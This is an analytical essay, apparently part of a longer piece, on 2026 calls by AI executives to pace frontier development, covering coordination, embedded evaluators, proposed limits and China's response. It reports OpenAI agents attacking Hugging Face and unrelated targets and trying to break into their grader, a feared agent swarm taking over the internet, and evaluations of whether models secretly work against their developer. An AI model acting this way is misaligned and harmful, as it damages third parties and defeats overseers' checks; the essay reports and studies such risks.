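In early June, Anthropic called for developers to slow or suspend their work, according to Khaleej Times' *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO* (2026). Tech Trenches describes this as a pledge that applied only if every rival did the same, and predicts that Anthropic will never have to keep it because a rival will refuse. A company in an assurance game would make this kind of offer sincerely, but a company with no intention of slowing down might also make it to get credit.

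In late July, employees of American AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that competition discourages any single company or country from slowing down, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so someone who doubts that AI is dangerous today but wants the option of slowing down later could still support the letter. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures a day after the letter came out, and thinks that not calling for an immediate slowdown helped attract them.

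The official OpenAI and Anthropic accounts supported the letter. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an interviewer that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* By then, anyone running an American AI company could know that staff at all its main rivals wanted the option, and that the rivals knew this too. But wanting the option did not commit the companies to using it.

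Amodei went further in his essay of September 12, committing Anthropic to giving independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access", whatever its rivals did. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that their governments then seek up to four levels of agreement with China. Altman replied the same day that he agreed and that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support within 48 hours.

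### Were they already willing?

Altman's reply suggests that the essay mostly revealed a willingness that was already there. He wrote that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI "in recent weeks" (post reproduced in The Times of Israel, *Tech bosses Sam Altman and Elon Musk back slowing AI development*, 2026). On the day the essay appeared, *Fortune* published an interview in which he hinted that a coordinated industry plan might be coming soon (Oreskovic, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, 2026). The companies may therefore have been talking privately before any of them posted.

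OpenAI had also hosted embedded evaluators before. The safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to work inside the company from July 21 to August 11, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They announced this only in October.

All this fits the hypothesis that talk reflects decisions already made. But Altman promised evaluators the same access that Amodei had just offered, and OpenAI later delivered much less. If OpenAI had already worked out its plan, Altman would probably have promised only what the company was ready to give. The essay may have led him to promise more.

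If so, competition could explain the promise just as well as trust could. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this works in recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. OpenAI could have matched Anthropic's pledge to avoid losing researchers, without expecting Anthropic to slow down. This kind of pressure probably works best for practices that require fairly little sacrifice. Researchers also want to work on the best models, so a company that gave up a year of progress might lose more researchers than it attracted.

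Events had also given every company the same new reasons to worry. Amodei wrote in his essay that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other services in July. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to break into the program that graded them. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

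A few days before the essay, Jacob Coxon, who had worked for OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry. He accused the companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Zee News' *It can take over the internet* (2026). The writer Jasmine Sun argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that worries about runaway agents then merged with public anger about data centres. Executives who had seen the same incidents and faced the same anger might have reached similar conclusions without reading each other's statements.

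Amodei's change of mind supports this explanation. The idea of a pause had been well known since the open letter of 2023, but he writes that it made little sense then because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says that faster progress and the Hugging Face attack persuaded him to slow down, after three years of hearing about a pause had not.

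### Why they did not slow down together

The executives made it common knowledge that they favoured pacing, but not that any of them would do it. Musk's three-word statement did not commit him to anything. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Altman said the shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it.

How much a company loses by waiting depends on what its rivals do. Each week it waits gives them a chance to release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*). OpenAI has said in its safety framework since 2025 that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar ones. The framework is public, so rivals know that OpenAI's caution depends partly on theirs.

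Even if AI companies trusted each other completely, they could break antitrust law by agreeing to limit what they produce, because they are competitors. Amodei wants the US government to grant a waiver. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, points out that Europe has no authority that companies could ask for one.

The companies also disagree about what to limit. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass human intelligence, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

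OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits based partly on *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A lower score means a better model, so companies would promise not to go below a certain score until they understood their systems better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think this would help, but less than other kinds of pacing (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). A company could cheat by building a very capable model that never used the letter Z and so predicted ordinary text badly.

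A limit on perplexity would stop the leader while the others caught up, whereas a limit on computing power would most restrict the company with the most chips. These unequal stakes could make it harder for companies to settle on one limit, as in the experiments by Crawford and colleagues. Even if companies agree that they should "pace the frontier", they still have to choose which limit to adopt.

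### What happened to the evaluators

Embedded evaluators could provide the verification that a promise to slow down would need. How well they could do this depends on how much companies let them see.

The idea spread quickly. On September 29 the heads of Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Anthropic, along with Brockman for OpenAI, signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists what it asks of companies:

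- internal controls on what their models can do
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- a board committee to oversee all of this

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, although the signatories agreed to keep meeting to develop industry standards. Within three weeks of the essay, the government and the companies had taken up the part of Amodei's plan that would not slow development. Similarly, Washington and Beijing agreed to a hotline but not to limits on the pace of development.

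On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models. Under Apollo's agreement, one of the most detailed, a team of six will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

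This is more than outside testers usually got, but it falls short of what an employee can see. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before they have a substantial conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that METR will get less access than it had proposed in October. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

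OpenAI replies that it expects to deepen these relationships and that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluations yet. It presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. If the accord was the main reason for the agreements, a government request may have done more to bring them about than the exchange of posts between rivals.

Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators. Thezvi concludes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully provided employee-like access, because both have trade secrets to protect. The Straits Times article on OpenAI's pilot review also mentions fears that evaluators could take secrets to rivals.

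### What the delays achieved

In the clearest sacrifices of 2026, AI companies seem to have been reacting more to what their own models could do than to the public calls. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead. That delay began before any of the calls. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in autumn because its new model, Astra, had turned out to be extremely good at hacking.

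The third decision was Anthropic's delay of *pretraining*, the initial training of its next model, by at least six weeks, until January. The delay came after the calls, and Amodei presented it as a step towards pacing. But unlike Anthropic's June pledge, it was not conditional on anything rivals did. A company that slows down on its own doesn't need to know that others are willing, so the delay is weak evidence that common knowledge led to the decision. Still, knowing that OpenAI was also worried might have made the delay seem less risky.

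UA.News reports that dozens of Anthropic engineers moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety work, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. The company also said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security by January. However, Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released new models on schedule in September and November. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Evaluators with full access could help determine whether the pause changed Anthropic's plans.

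The six-week delay may be as substantial a sacrifice as Amodei says, but its effect on safety could be much smaller. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, although he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic is still doing smaller-scale research, which can improve its methods during the delay.

Both can be right, because Amodei describes how much time one company gives up on one training run, while Lifland estimates when dangerous AI will arrive. A company can make a large sacrifice by delaying a run and still postpone the arrival of dangerous AI very little.

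Anthropic's other new commitment may do more. For 14 days after training each new frontier model, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimated the effect of such waiting periods on two milestones, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect on superintelligence:

| Waiting period | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
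|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (for 60 days) |

These figures assume that developers keep to the waiting period with each new model as AI progress accelerates. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results are not independent of Lifland's. They explain that the delays are fairly short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but in this model a 60-day wait would add about a third of a year.

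### Chinese companies

In the second step of Amodei's plan, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits. The plan did not offer Chinese companies a part in this step, and left dealing with China to governments. ChinaTalk's discussion of the essay describes two leading Chinese developers, Zhipu and Moonshot, as carrying on with their work. This doesn't show that they would have refused a reciprocal offer, since the essay didn't make one.

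Chinese developers' behaviour might also matter less than supporters of racing assume. ChinaTalk compares them to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. If American companies released each new model six months later, Chinese companies would have to wait longer to learn from it, so the gap might stay about the same. This argument applies more to delayed releases than to delayed research.

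American companies may therefore be able to take some precautions without first knowing whether Chinese companies would do the same. But the many years of slower development that Lifland thinks will be necessary would require much more trust than a modest delay.

### One essay, two governments

Amodei wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China. In the same essay, he warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on China's remote access to data centres abroad. In The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha counted three paragraphs in the essay on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

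Chinese officials responded mainly to the restrictions. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

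Readers in San Francisco could see the essay as an offer to slow down, while those in Beijing could see it as a plan to make China slow down more. On Lewis's account, the essay therefore did not give them common knowledge of a shared option. Days earlier, three American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of maliciously copying American models, which probably made the reading in Beijing more natural.

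China's commerce ministry went further and called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The ministry treated one American executive's views as US policy, which mirrors the mistake Sourbut found in the American newsletter.

President Trump was rejecting those views at the time. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* reports that he said "whoever wins AI, wins" on September 13, and the next day called efforts to slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that Altman replied indirectly, saying Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. Beijing also attacked the essay, as a plan to contain China.

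Amodei had reasons for combining the two messages. He thinks a secure American lead makes it safe to slow down, and few American politicians would support a plan that seemed to give the lead away. In the game with a political penalty, *k*, chip controls make restraint easier to defend at home, but they also give Beijing more reason to doubt that Washington wants joint restraint. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. Bauschard (2026) warns in *The Race to What?* that if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength, the United States may not be able to control it either.

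Despite these reactions, the two governments agreed on an incident channel and another round of AI talks at their summit 12 days after the essay. Harsh public statements evidently didn't prevent steps that required little of either government. But the summit isn't evidence that the essay helped, since the governments had already agreed to the dialogue in May and neither accepted pacing.

The objections from Beijing were mainly to containment, so a proposal without chip controls might have been better received, but Amodei did not offer one. In November he praised the new hotline in a footnote and again called for the United States to maintain its export controls.

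### Whose interests do the calls serve?

Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Sinha answers with the economist George Stigler's theory of *regulatory capture*, which holds that industries usually acquire regulation because they benefit from it. A company that can afford safety tests and evaluators might welcome a law requiring them, because smaller rivals would struggle to pay.

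David Sacks made this charge in October 2025, when he was the White House's AI adviser, accusing Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of using fear to capture regulators (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't want him to set the pace. Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI when the first essay came out, and a company in the lead has more to gain than its rivals from a rule that preserves everyone's position. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and it raised $81.3 billion when it listed in November, 11 days before the second essay.

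Albergotti replies that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it". They may well be sincere, but a company can believe in a rule and also profit from it. Amodei's proposals are better evidence. He wants a federal law to set a minimum standard that American states could exceed, and he doesn't want compliance with it to protect companies from lawsuits. A company seeking regulation to protect itself would normally ask for the opposite on both points. His waiting period would also apply most directly to the companies with the strongest models, including his own.

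Amodei's support for chip controls is harder to separate from Anthropic's interests. Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, and the controls make it harder for Chinese companies to build better ones. Amodei may support the controls purely because he fears what an authoritarian government would do with powerful AI. But the controls are the part of his plan that most obviously benefits Anthropic commercially, and the part that Beijing attacked.
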